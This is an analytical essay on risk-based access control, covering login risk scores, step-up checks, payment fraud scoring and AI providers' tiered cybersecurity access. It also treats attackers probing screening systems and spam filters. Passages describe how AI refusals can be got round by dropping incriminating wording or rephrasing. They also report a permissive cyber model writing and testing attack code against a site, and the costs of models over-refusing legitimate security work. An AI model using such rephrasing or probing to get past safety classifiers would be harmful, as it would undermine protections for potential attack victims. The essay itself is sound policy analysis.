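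A better formula can block more attacks using the same information, without asking users for more proof more often. One study compared a LinkedIn-style score with a simple exact-match score, both based on the IP address and the user agent. The LinkedIn-style score could block 99% of targeted attacks while asking a typical user with 12 earlier logins for more proof at every twelfth login. When the simple score asked equally often, it blocked only 75%. To block 98%, it had to ask more often than every second login.

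Wiefling and colleagues examined 247 features, looking for ones that varied enough to be hard to guess and that separated attackers from students. Only the IP address worked by itself. Seven others were strong additions to it, including the region, the internet provider, the time of day and the round-trip time of a message. The server measures all of these itself, so the user's computer can't simply report a false value. Another 27, such as the user agent and the screen size, were useful but came from the user's device, where an attacker can change them.

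A cookie, a small file that the site leaves in the browser, best separated the simulated attackers from the students. Wiefling and colleagues still advise against using it, or at least urge great care, because the scores they tested had no way to cancel an old cookie. Anyone who stole one could use it to make every later login look safe.

### Tests on 3.3 million customers

The 2022 study of the telecoms company Telenor, which the first section introduced, covered 31.3 million login attempts over a year, of which 12.5 million succeeded. Wiefling and colleagues used a LinkedIn-style score there too. For a customer with 12 earlier logins, it asked for more proof once in the following number of logins:

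| Attacks blocked | Naive attacker | VPN attacker | Targeted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | Never | 12 | 12 |

The last few attacks are the most expensive to block. Going from 98% to 99.9% of targeted attacks quadruples the number of interruptions.

The service asked customers with 12 earlier logins for extra authentication at every fourth login. Wiefling and colleagues describe this as "rarely", which is debatable. Most customers had fewer than 12 earlier logins, and the average was 3.8. At four logins, a service that blocked 99% of targeted attacks asked at every second login, which isn't much better than asking every time.

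At the 99% setting, the system asked people who logged in once a week or less for extra verification almost every time, compared with every fourth time for daily users. Wiefling and colleagues explain that devices, browsers and addresses are more likely to have changed after a long gap. The formula also gives rare visitors a higher starting score, because its last factor divides by the user's share of all logins. A new or occasional user can therefore look risky without having done anything suspicious.

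The scores of legitimate users fell as their histories grew. Wiefling and colleagues therefore tried a threshold that starts high and falls as a user logs in more times. A version trained on the first 100,000 logins blocked more than 99% of targeted attackers, and the typical user had to give extra proof at no more than half of their logins.

The Telenor data also contained 87 real takeovers confirmed by the company's security team. A threshold that caught 78% of them interrupted a customer with 12 earlier logins at every sixth login, while catching 90% required interrupting that customer every time. The sample is small, but it suggests that simulated attackers may be easier to catch than the most determined real ones. However, 97% of the attacks the study identified came from a different country than the victim's, so even a modest score stops most of them.

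A result from Wiefling and colleagues seems to contradict the LinkedIn study. When they added attack data about addresses and browsers to the score, it became worse at separating customers from every kind of attacker. They blame this on attackers choosing popular browsers, which gave honest customers with the same browsers high scores. Their method probably matters too, because they counted how often a value appeared in failed logins. That count is high for any popular browser, even if hardly any of its users are thieves. LinkedIn's reputation scores, by contrast, were meant to estimate how likely a given address was to be abusive, which is what the formula requires.

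### How well step-up checks work

A flagged login usually leads to a step-up check. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how well these checks worked at Google, using over 350,000 checks given to hijackers and 1.2 million given to users Google considered legitimate.

The hijackers belonged to three groups. Bots tried stolen or guessed passwords on huge numbers of accounts. Bulk phishers tricked people into typing their passwords into fake pages. Targeted attackers went after particular people and might spend weeks on one person. Google's *New research* (2019) mentions criminals who offered to break into a single account for about $750, and estimates that one user in a million faces this level of risk.

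| Check | Bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped | Users on a new device who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Yes" on a registered phone | 100% | 99% | 90% | 38% |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% | 62% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | No figure | 5% |
| Name the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% | 66% |
| Give the phone number on the account | 100% | 26% | 50% | 65% |
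| Name the place of the last login | 100% | 10% | No figure | 77% |

Some of these figures come from small samples, and the 79% for targeted attacks has a margin of error of 26 percentage points. The bot figures may also overstate how well the checks work, since some bots only tested whether a password was valid and never tried to pass the checks.

The checks differ mainly in whether the attacker can get the answer. A phishing page can ask for the victim's phone number and city along with the password, and most people know both. It can also ask for a code, but the attacker has to use it before it expires. Doerfler and colleagues think that the tap on a phone works better than a text message because the phone shows the device and location of the person trying to log in. A victim who sees an unfamiliar city can refuse. Security keys, small devices that check that the website is genuine, stopped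 every attack in the data, though few users had one.

Phishers could also answer most of the questions that honest users found easiest. Google's system therefore chooses the strongest check that the account holder should be able to pass. Someone who fails it isn't offered an easier one, because attackers would then fail on purpose until they reached the question about the city.

Honest users had a lot of trouble with the checks, and only 48% of the logins that led to one succeeded in the same session. Within a week, however, 97.3% of these users got into their accounts, often by going back to a familiar device or network, compared with 95.8% of people who needed only a password. The group with checks may have included some hijackers, so the true figure for honest users could be higher.

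In an experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them, and 34% couldn't remember their backup email address. Google says this is why it doesn't ask for extra proof of identity at every login. Because logins are scored first, most people avoid a check that many would fail at first.

Doerfler and colleagues found that Google's system stopped more than 99.99% of the bots' attempts and 92% of the attacks that began with phishing. The data are from 2017 and 2018, and the researchers call these figures a snapshot of an arms race. They also describe a weakness of any system that learns from history. Once a phisher got into an account, Google didn't challenge the phisher's later logins, because they now looked normal.

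### What goes into a payment score

A bank that scores a payment can use most of the signals from the login and also knows what the customer is trying to do. It looks at the amount, the type of shop, the recipient's country and the time since the last payment. It compares these with the customer's usual spending and with known fraud patterns. A small purchase followed within minutes by several large ones may mean that a thief has tested a stolen card and found that it works. Online shops can add the delivery address and the device.

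The time available to score a payment depends on its type. When a customer taps a card in a shop, the request goes through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which has to approve or decline it within a second or two. Scoring can take only a fraction of that time. An online shop can approve an order at once and have an employee review it before the goods ship. Instant bank transfers in the euro area arrive within ten seconds, and the money is hard to recover afterwards, so the bank has to catch any suspicious transfer before the money is sent.

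As with logins, most payments that a score flags are honest. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), gives a fraud rate of about 15 in every 100,000 card payments for 2024. Suppose a score catches 90% of these frauds and wrongly flags only 1% of honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 13 or 14 frauds and about 1,000 honest purchases. A bank that declined every flagged payment would block more than 70 honest purchases for each fraud it stopped.

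### Learning from disputed charges

When a customer pays, the bank doesn't know whether its decision is right. It often finds out when the customer notices a strange charge on a statement and disputes it. If the bank accepts the claim, it returns the money and may recover it from the shop through a process called a chargeback. The bank can also label the payment as fraud and use it to train the next version of the score.

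Fraud labels arrive weeks or months late. A model trained on last month's payments will treat many frauds as honest because nobody has complained yet. The labels are also unreliable, because some people never notice a small theft and others dispute purchases they made themselves. The EBA and ECB warn against automatically counting refunded direct debits as fraud, because customers also ask for refunds for other reasons.

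When a bank declines a payment, there is no charge to dispute, so the bank may never find out whether the payment was legitimate. Freeman and colleagues had the same problem at LinkedIn. Apart from the botnet's logins, they couldn't tell which of the logins blocked by the old defences were real attacks, so they left the unclear ones out. A score trained only on the attempts it allowed can keep producing the same false alarms for years. A step-up check provides some evidence, because a customer who passes was probably flagged wrongly.

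AI providers get even less feedback. A cardholder has a reason to look for theft and somebody to report it to. The victim of a computer virus usually can't tell which AI model helped write it, if any did, so the provider may never learn that it answered a request it should have refused.

### Letting low-risk payments through

European law requires two-factor authentication, which it calls strong customer authentication, for most electronic payments. Under one exemption, a bank or payment company whose fraud rate is low enough may skip the check for online payments of up to €500 that it has analyzed and found to be low-risk.

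Many online card payments go through a system called 3-D Secure. The shop sends details of the purchase and the device to the bank that issued the card, which scores the risk. If the risk is low, the payment goes through and the customer may not notice the check. Otherwise the bank asks the customer to approve the payment, perhaps in its app.

In 2024, according to the EBA and ECB, the low-risk exemption accounted for about 29% of the online card payments that went through without strong authentication. Banks rarely used it for transfers, perhaps out of caution. A company that uses an exemption is liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised, which seems sensible because the company chose to skip the check.

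Card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it inside the European Economic Area, and three times the rate by value when the shop's bank was outside the area. These figures are consistent with checks reducing fraud, but they can't show by how much, because banks don't choose at random which payments to check. Transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without it, and the EBA and ECB think this is because banks apply it to the larger and riskier ones.

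Total payment fraud in the area rose by 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Card fraud grew by only 4%, to €1.3 billion, while fraudulent transfers grew by 24%, to €2.5 billion. The problem appears to be still growing. The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reports an increase of more than a quarter in Ireland in 2025.

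More than half of the value of fraudulent transfers came from criminals manipulating the payer, for instance by posing as the bank and persuading a customer to move their savings to a "safe" account. The customer then passes the check because they are using their own phone and fingerprint. The EBA (2025) concedes that this kind of fraud needs new defences.

### A better score or a better check?

Results from LinkedIn and Google allow a rough comparison between blocking suspicious logins and asking for further proof of identity, though the two companies faced different attackers. LinkedIn's score flagged 77% of the logins to compromised accounts and 10% of honest logins. Blocking every flagged login would therefore stop 77% of these attacks, but also 10% of honest logins. Sending a code by text message instead would stop about 74% of the attacks if it worked as well as it did at Google, where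 it stopped 96% of bulk phishers. At Google, 97.9% of users who faced a check on their phone got into their accounts within a week. At that rate, only about 0.2% of honest logins would end in a lockout of more than a week, compared with the 10% that would be blocked outright.

The share of attacks stopped depends heavily on both the check and the score. Asking for the place of the last login stopped only 10% of phishers, so a service using that check would stop about 8% of the attacks, and only 10% even if its score flagged every attack. The text message would stop only about 6% if the service used the rule that flags new countries, which caught 6.7% of these attacks.

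Adding a check between allowing and blocking helped more than making the score more accurate where the score was already decent and the check required something the attacker didn't have. At LinkedIn, the more accurate score helped more when the alternative was the country rule, which hardly ever triggered a check for the attackers who mattered. Neither a phone code nor a fingerprint does much to stop a payment that the account holder has been talked into making.

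Misuse of an AI model is often more like a transfer that the account holder was manipulated into making than a login with a stolen password, because the person making the request usually is the account holder. A step-up check for a risky AI request is useful only if it requires something that honest users can supply and malicious ones mostly can't, such as an employer's confirmation of the work.

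## How AI providers vary refusals by user and request

OpenAI and Anthropic both verify users for computer security work. Users who prove their identity, and in the stricter tiers their profession, get answers that the models refuse to give everyone else.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, alongside the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could serve either defence or attack. Individuals could verify their identity on a website, and companies could apply for a team. Researchers who wanted even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group.

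In April, OpenAI added tiers with stricter verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on security tasks. Anthropic was much more cautious with Mythos Preview, giving access to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely.

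By 7 May 2026 there were three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The first two differ in how they respond to the request for attack code against the React flaw. The second and third differ on a follow-up request to try the attack on a live website by running a harmless command there. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check whether the user's own systems were exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the site and tested it on a local server, which it broke into.

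Nothing in this prompt shows that the user has permission to attack the website. OpenAI's terms require it, but the model mostly has to rely on the user's tier. Vetting can establish that the user is a professional tester, but it reveals little about whether this website belongs to a client. This is like giving someone a classified document after checking their clearance but not their need to know.

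OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from 5 November 2026, describes a newer model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. This training should help when a model strays onto systems that nobody mentioned. It helps less with a dishonest user, because the user sets the scope.

### Filters outside the model and refusals inside it

In August 2026, OpenAI reorganised the higher levels into two tiers of Daybreak, its security product range. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for approved defenders (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work.

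OpenAI also measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as requests for ways to bypass a login or for attacks that combine several flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with 57.3%, and the new GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%.

The first two figures are for the same model with and without the outer filters. Removing the filters made almost no difference, and the model's own training accounted for nearly all the remaining refusals. OpenAI chose unusually risky requests for this test, and Blue probably helps more with ordinary defensive work. But the result suggests that switching off a classifier isn't enough to allow the riskiest requests. The provider also needs a differently trained model, which is slower and more expensive to make.

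A more permissive model isn't always better. In another OpenAI test, models had to search software for flaws and write a report. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports.

One of the published examples shows how hard it is to define what stays blocked. The user asks for a program that gets around the password store on a Mac and reads the browser's cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. Of the four combinations of model and access that OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red access complied. Yet in May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities that its safeguards would continue to block for vetted defenders. The two positions are compatible if the user has permission to take the cookies, since that isn't theft, but the prompt alone can't establish that permission.

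Defenders had good reason to complain about the filters. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said that Blue closed a gap that had hurt Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its staff could not use the leading models while responding to a break-in.

### Different rules for different models

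By late November 2026, the outcome depended on the model as well as the user. OpenAI set out the following rules:

| Model | Not approved, or switched off | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
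| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

The same Blue user might therefore get an answer from GPT-6 Sol and a refusal from GPT-6.2 Astra. This makes sense if the newer model's answer could do more damage, but it also forces many defenders to choose between the most lenient model and the newest one. OpenAI said it was working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue users as well.

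After approval, an administrator has to enable the access for particular people or projects. Someone using OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, through a ChatGPT account must also switch it on before making a request. An approved user who leaves it off gets the same refusals as everyone else. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and organisations may not pass their access on to customers.

OpenAI kept the tightest control over its newest security model. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that GPT-6 Cyber would at first go to a small number of approved customers, because of concerns that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if attackers gained access to it.

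### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with a single level of access. In July 2026, Anthropic was offering it free of charge for two of its model families, Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced an expansion in August. Since 6 October 2026, the programme has had three tiers, which also cover recent Mythos models. Anthropic describes them as follows:

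| Tier | What it unlocks | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, and checking and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems to test its defences, and writing the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

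Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, damage in the physical world, and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service until it stops working. These bans add to those on extortion, election interference and stated malicious intent. Some of the prohibited acts are close to permitted work. For example, a team with Specialized Access may test whether an intruder could take over a power grid but may not use the model to cause a blackout.

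The highest tier includes a test of need, like McGraw's model for secret documents. Applicants must describe what they can't do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. A company doesn't qualify just because it operates a power grid, since most of its security staff only defend the grid.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. In-house teams that apply for Red Team Access must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. This addresses the problem of the unknown website better than a check on the tester's identity does. But the organisation makes this promise when it applies, so the model can't tell whether anyone approved a particular test.

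A security firm needs further approval before it uses the programme for clients. In the main arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers write prompts, because the person writing them could be someone whom neither Anthropic nor perhaps even the security firm had vetted.

Approval lifts only the safeguards for computer security. Anthropic's biology safeguards stay on in all three tiers, so an approved tester who asks about a dangerous pathogen gets no special treatment. This makes sense because a hacking certificate is no evidence that someone runs a proper laboratory. A similar scheme for biologists would need different evidence.

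OpenAI requires individual applicants to its programme to be at least 18, and it turns down anyone whose identity check shows them to be younger.

### Answering with a weaker model

Both companies have also used fallback models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, classifiers detected signs of suspicious security activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes as less capable at security tasks. The user still got a response, and the technical logs and a notice in the command-line version of Codex showed which model had produced it.

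Anthropic's fallback for Fable 5 serves the same purpose. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a version of the company's Mythos model class. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but it released Fable 5 to the public in June.

Like a step-up check, a fallback reduces the harm from a false positive, so the provider can use a lower threshold. But the fallback only improves safety if the weaker model can't or won't do the dangerous part of the task. If GPT-5.2 would write the same attack code, sending the request there would achieve nothing. And if an honest user needs the stronger model for a difficult repair, the fallback is little better than a refusal.

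How long a downgrade lasts also matters. OpenAI at first checked whole accounts, and affected users could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by joining Trusted Access. The company recognised that joining wouldn't suit everybody, so it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. A programmer who asked one odd question would then keep the better model for everything else. However, like NIST's singular systems, these checks can't detect a worrying pattern across several requests.

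Sometimes a provider doesn't trust its filters enough to release a model to the public. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Such a pause prevents the public from misusing the new models, but it also withholds them from the surely much larger number of people who would never have asked them anything dangerous. OpenAI's rules for GPT-6.2 were less restrictive, since people without approval could use the models under standard safeguards.

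### Should refusals depend on the user's intent?

Researchers at the AI security company Irregular think providers rely too much on what users seem to intend. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, they argue that a refusal should rest on the technical content of a request. They tested two prompts that both asked a model to search an organisation's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, download them and delete the activity logs. The prompts differed only in their opening words, but three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

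This is a serious weakness, because an attacker can simply leave out the incriminating words. The Irregular researchers propose rating each request on five properties:

- **Offensive action contribution** is how much of an attack the answer would complete.
- **Offensive risk** is the harm to expect if somebody uses the answer to attack. It takes into account how far the damage could spread, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely defenders are to notice.
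- **Technical complexity** is the amount of expertise that the answer supplies.
- **Defensive benefit** is how much the answer could improve the security of the user or their organisation.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users** is how often honest people make such requests.

The model's contribution to a possible attack grows with its share of the work. The contribution is minimal if a user has the model look for common weaknesses in a program, meaningful if the model must also write code to exploit them, and nearly complete if it must then find victims and run the code against them.

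The ratings can separate requests that look alike. Two prompts in the paper ask how to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, puts both in the same category, but the experts gave the Cisco request a higher offensive risk. Many ordinary Windows programs start automatically, and antivirus software would probably detect abuse. The Cisco request is less common among honest users and requires more expertise, and abuse is harder to detect on the device.

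Each provider would choose its own rules for turning the ratings into decisions. The paper's strictest example allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit.

Ratings of content can't distinguish a defender from a criminal when both ask for the React attack code. They also leave out a user's admission of a bad purpose, which is useful evidence.

The ratings also involve guesswork. The experts disagreed, for instance, about whether extracting data from a particular Windows file required an apprentice or an experienced practitioner. Their estimates of how common a request was depended on where they had worked. The paper recommends basing these estimates on real data, and acknowledges that the framework evaluates each prompt in isolation.

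### Combining the two approaches

The paper suggests combining its ratings with access tiers, so that verified users get more permissive rules. The inequality for choosing a threshold shows how this could work. A provider should refuse when the probability of misuse, *p*, is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from refusing an honest user and *M* is the harm from helping an attacker. The content of the request determines *F* and *M*, and facts about the user change *p*.

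In an invented example, 2% of anonymous users who make a request intend to misuse the answer, compared with 0.1% of vetted users. To keep things simple, these percentages are the same for all three requests:

| Request | *M* | *F* | Refuse if *p* exceeds | Anonymous user | Vetted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scanner for a published flaw | 10 | 10 | 50% | Answer | Answer |
| Attack code for the flaw | 1,000 | 10 | About 1% | Refuse | Answer |
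| An attack on a power grid | 100,000 | 10 | About 0.01% | Refuse | Refuse |

Vetting changes only the second decision. The scanner is safe enough for anyone, and the attack on the grid is so harmful that even a 0.1% chance of misuse is too high. The provider could still help a few specialists who test grids for a living. They have a greater need, which raises *F*, and stricter vetting should lower *p*. This is roughly the argument for a tier like Specialized Access.

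The five properties don't provide enough information to calculate *p* in the inequality. They include the frequency of legitimate use but not of illegitimate use, and a rare request can be innocent if criminals hardly ever make it either. The paper suggests adding the frequency of illegitimate use, and notes that the ratio of the two may matter more than the legitimate frequency alone. A provider needs that ratio and should estimate it separately for each tier.

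Vetting gives the provider evidence about a group of users, and the provider can estimate from past abuse how often members of that group misuse such answers. Neither side of the debate therefore has to guess what an individual user is thinking.

### How the parts compare with access control

In access control terms, these systems define the requester by more than an account. With Daybreak, the requester is a particular user in an approved workspace, or a program connected to an approved project, with the permission switched on. The resource has two layers, the model and its answer. OpenAI can let a Blue user talk to GPT-6.2 Astra but withhold an answer, or it can deny the user access to GPT-6 Cyber altogether.

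The step-up check is the part of risk-adaptive access control that applies least well to AI refusals. A bank customer enters a code and finishes the payment half a minute later. An AI user who is refused can apply for verification, but Anthropic's target for a decision is two days even for its lowest tier. Professionals who plan ahead can wait that long, but a small company that has just discovered an intruder cannot.

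Another difference is that a prompt is both the request and much of the evidence about it. A login server itself measures signals such as how long a message takes to travel, whereas an AI user writes the words that the classifier scores. GPT-5.5 users might see a notice after a flagged request that advised them to "try rephrasing your request" if the flag seemed wrong. This helps a defender who chose a clumsy phrase, but rewording can also change the score without changing what the user plans to do, so a provider needs some evidence that the user didn't write.

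Unlike some payments, an AI model's answer can't be recalled once the user has received it. In November 2026, OpenAI said it had corrected a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts. Any criminals using those accounts would have kept the answers they had already received.

Providers have more control when a model carries out a task itself, because they can interrupt it partway through. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use a review mode that evaluates actions requiring elevated permissions before the model takes them. This helps guard against the model's mistakes, but a malicious customer has no reason to turn it on. Goller, the security architect at Illumio, argues that the most important controls are those in the customer's own systems that limit what the model can reach. Such controls help protect the customer, but they do little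 to protect anyone the customer decides to attack.

Trained models also enforce rules less reliably than ordinary software. Once a file server determines that a user may open a document, it opens the document. But even with Red access, GPT-5.5-Cyber failed to complete more than 40% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test.

OpenAI now recommends that new customers use the React prompt from its May example to check whether their access works. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* warns that attack code is "one possible outcome, not a guaranteed response", and that a refusal alone doesn't prove that access is missing. An administrator who sees a refusal therefore can't be sure whether somebody chose the wrong setting, the request broke a rule or the model was just being cautious, whereas on a file server they could find the cause by checking the access list.

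Finally, someone who gets a refusal can often try another model, whereas someone refused by an archive with the only copy of a secret document can't get it elsewhere. In February, OpenAI expected many models to have strong security skills soon, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For an AI provider, *M* should therefore be only the extra harm that its answer makes possible compared with the best available substitute. If a free model would write the same attack code, a refusal mostly inconveniences honest users. A refusal still protects people when the substitutes are clearly worse, but less so as they improve.

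A provider should therefore relax its rules for a given model over time. OpenAI's rules in late November were consistent with that, whatever the company's reasons. Blue users got fewer refusals from GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, while OpenAI kept the standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 models.

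## Learning where the boundary lies by testing it

People can often tell how a risk-based system has rated them from the way it treats them. A bank customer can tell whether something looked unusual by whether the bank asks for a code. Attackers exploit this by probing, which means making harmless or low-stakes attempts to learn how the system will treat a later, serious one. The clearest example comes from US airports.

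### Who gets searched at the airport

In 1999, the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed CAPS, a computer system that scored airline passengers against a secret profile of a likely terrorist. It flagged those with the highest scores on each flight, plus a few passengers at random, for more thorough checks by security staff. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that this was less secure than choosing passengers entirely at random.

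The profile was secret, but flagged passengers noticed when staff unpacked their bags or sent them to a separate line. A terrorist group could therefore put a member on an ordinary flight without a weapon and see whether the member got extra attention. If so, the group would try someone else. Once it found a member who consistently got no extra attention, it could send that person with a weapon. The test flights carried little risk, because travelling without a weapon is not a crime.

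Chakrabarti and Strauss compared two airports that can each search 8% of passengers thoroughly. One picks them all at random, while the other picks 6% by profile and 2% at random. They assumed that a thorough search catches 75% of attackers and an ordinary one 25%. If the group sends somebody whom the profile never flags, the airports catch the following shares:

- **Random searches only:** 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 6% + 23% = 29%
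- **Profile and random searches:** 0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 1.5% + 24.5% = 26%

The difference is three percentage points, although Chakrabarti and Strauss give it as four.

On the same assumptions, a profile that flags a share *C* of attackers catches 26% + *C* / 2 of them. It matches random searching when *C* is 6%. If it flags half of the attackers who haven't tested it, the airport catches 51% of that group. Compared with random searching, profiling therefore catches three percentage points fewer of the attackers who have probed successfully and 22 points more of those who haven't. With these numbers, profiling is still better unless about 88% of attackers have found a way past the profile. Chakrabarti and Strauss accept that even a crude profile may flag many individual terrorists. They worry about an organised group, which needs to get only one member through.

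They also simulated how many test flights a group would need, running 7,000 attacks for each version of the profile and each number of flights. Profiling did worse than random searching once the group required four unflagged flights before an attack. After six unflagged flights, the profile was useless. Its accuracy made little difference to this result.

A better profile mainly forces the group to look longer for a member the profile misses. In the most accurate version, terrorists scored an average of 70 out of 100 and other passengers 20, with a standard deviation of 20 for both. Such a profile would flag about five in six terrorists, so a group would have to try about six people to find one who isn't flagged. The simulated group could recruit indefinitely, but a real one might run out of volunteers or attract attention while looking for them.

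### When a test puts the attacker off

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, make two objections. Members of a group may not be independent, since intelligence services that know about one may recognise the others. A test can also go badly for the attacker, who may then give up.

In their example, a lone terrorist has a 60% chance of being on the list for thorough screening, which would stop him 85% of the time. Ordinary screening would stop him only 20% of the time. He attacks only if he has at least a 25% chance of success.

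Without a test flight, his chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so he attacks. With a test flight, he has a 60% chance of discovering that he is on the list, in which case he stays at home because an attack would have only a 15% chance of success. Otherwise he attacks, with an 80% chance of success. His overall chance of success with a test flight is therefore 0.4 × 80% = 32%, lower than the 41% without one.

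This depends on how much risk he tolerates. If he would attack even with a 15% chance of success, the test changes nothing. If he needs a 50% chance, he would never attack without a test, so the test raises his chance of success from zero to 32%. Probing helps the airport only when the minimum chance he would accept lies between 15% and 41%.

The result also depends on his acting alone. If a group has two members and the system judges them independently, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. The group then succeeds 0.64 × 80% = 51% of the time, compared with 41% without probing. Martonosi and Barnett write that similar examples of deterrence exist for groups, but in this example adding a second member is enough to make probing worthwhile.

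### Why the basic check matters most

The two papers disagree about probing but agree about what to improve. Martonosi and Barnett's model shows why. If few passengers get a random search, the chance *Q* of stopping an attacker is approximately

*Q* = *p*₁ + *C* × (*p*₂ − *p*₁).

Here *p*₁ is the chance that the basic check stops the attacker, *p*₂ is the chance that the thorough check does, and *C* is the chance that the profile flags the attacker. Everybody goes through the basic check, so *p*₁ counts in full. The additional benefit of the thorough check is multiplied by *C* because it applies only when the attacker is flagged.

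Martonosi and Barnett guess that *p*₁ is 20%, *p*₂ is 50% and *C* is 50%, which makes *Q* 35%. Any of these changes would raise it to 40%:

| What improves | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The basic check, which is also part of the thorough one | Stops 20% | Stops 25% |
| The additional part of the thorough check | Thorough check stops 50% | Thorough check stops 60% |
| The profile | Flags 50% of attackers | Flags 67% of attackers |

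The basic check needs the smallest improvement. For an attacker who has learned how to avoid the profile, *C* is zero and *Q* is *p*₁. Improving the profile or the thorough search then achieves nothing unless the better profile catches that attacker again.

Chakrabarti and Strauss get a similar result. When they raise the detection rate of the ordinary search from 25% to 40%, random searching catches 42.8% of attackers instead of 29%. They add that a basic check is hard to probe, because to find out whether a scanner detects explosives, someone has to bring explosives and risk prison.

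Deterrence can increase the benefit. Martonosi and Barnett suppose that the minimum chance of success terrorists will accept is equally likely to lie anywhere between 25% and 75%. Raising *Q* from 35% to 40% then reduces the overall probability of a successful attack from 52% to 42%, because some terrorists no longer try.

However, a five-point improvement may be far more burdensome in one place than in another. US airports handled over 639 million passengers a year when Chakrabarti and Strauss wrote, and a slower basic check would delay all of them. Martonosi and Barnett acknowledge that some improvements may be easier to make than others and that nobody knows the true values in their model, so they do not recommend a policy.

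### What an attacker can learn from yes or no

Airport passengers can't change their profile much, so a group looks for a different person to send. Someone sending an email or a payment can change the attempt itself. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) analysed this as a game between a spam filter and a spammer who knows exactly how the filter works. The filter adds up points for suspicious features and blocks any message whose total is above a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the message is worth.

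Suppose a message is four points above the threshold. Disguising the product's name removes five points but loses €50 in sales because fewer readers understand the offer. Adding either of two harmless phrases removes two points and loses €10. The spammer adds both phrases if getting the message through is worth more than €20. A feature protects the filter only as much as it is expensive to change. Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that anticipates such changes, and it could do much better than an ordinary one in spam tests.

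Real spammers don't know the filter's points, but they can experiment. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many attempts this takes if each reveals only whether the filter blocked the message. Their attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message. Attackers don't have to work out the entire filter, because they only need a version that gets through and serves their purpose almost as well as the best possible one.

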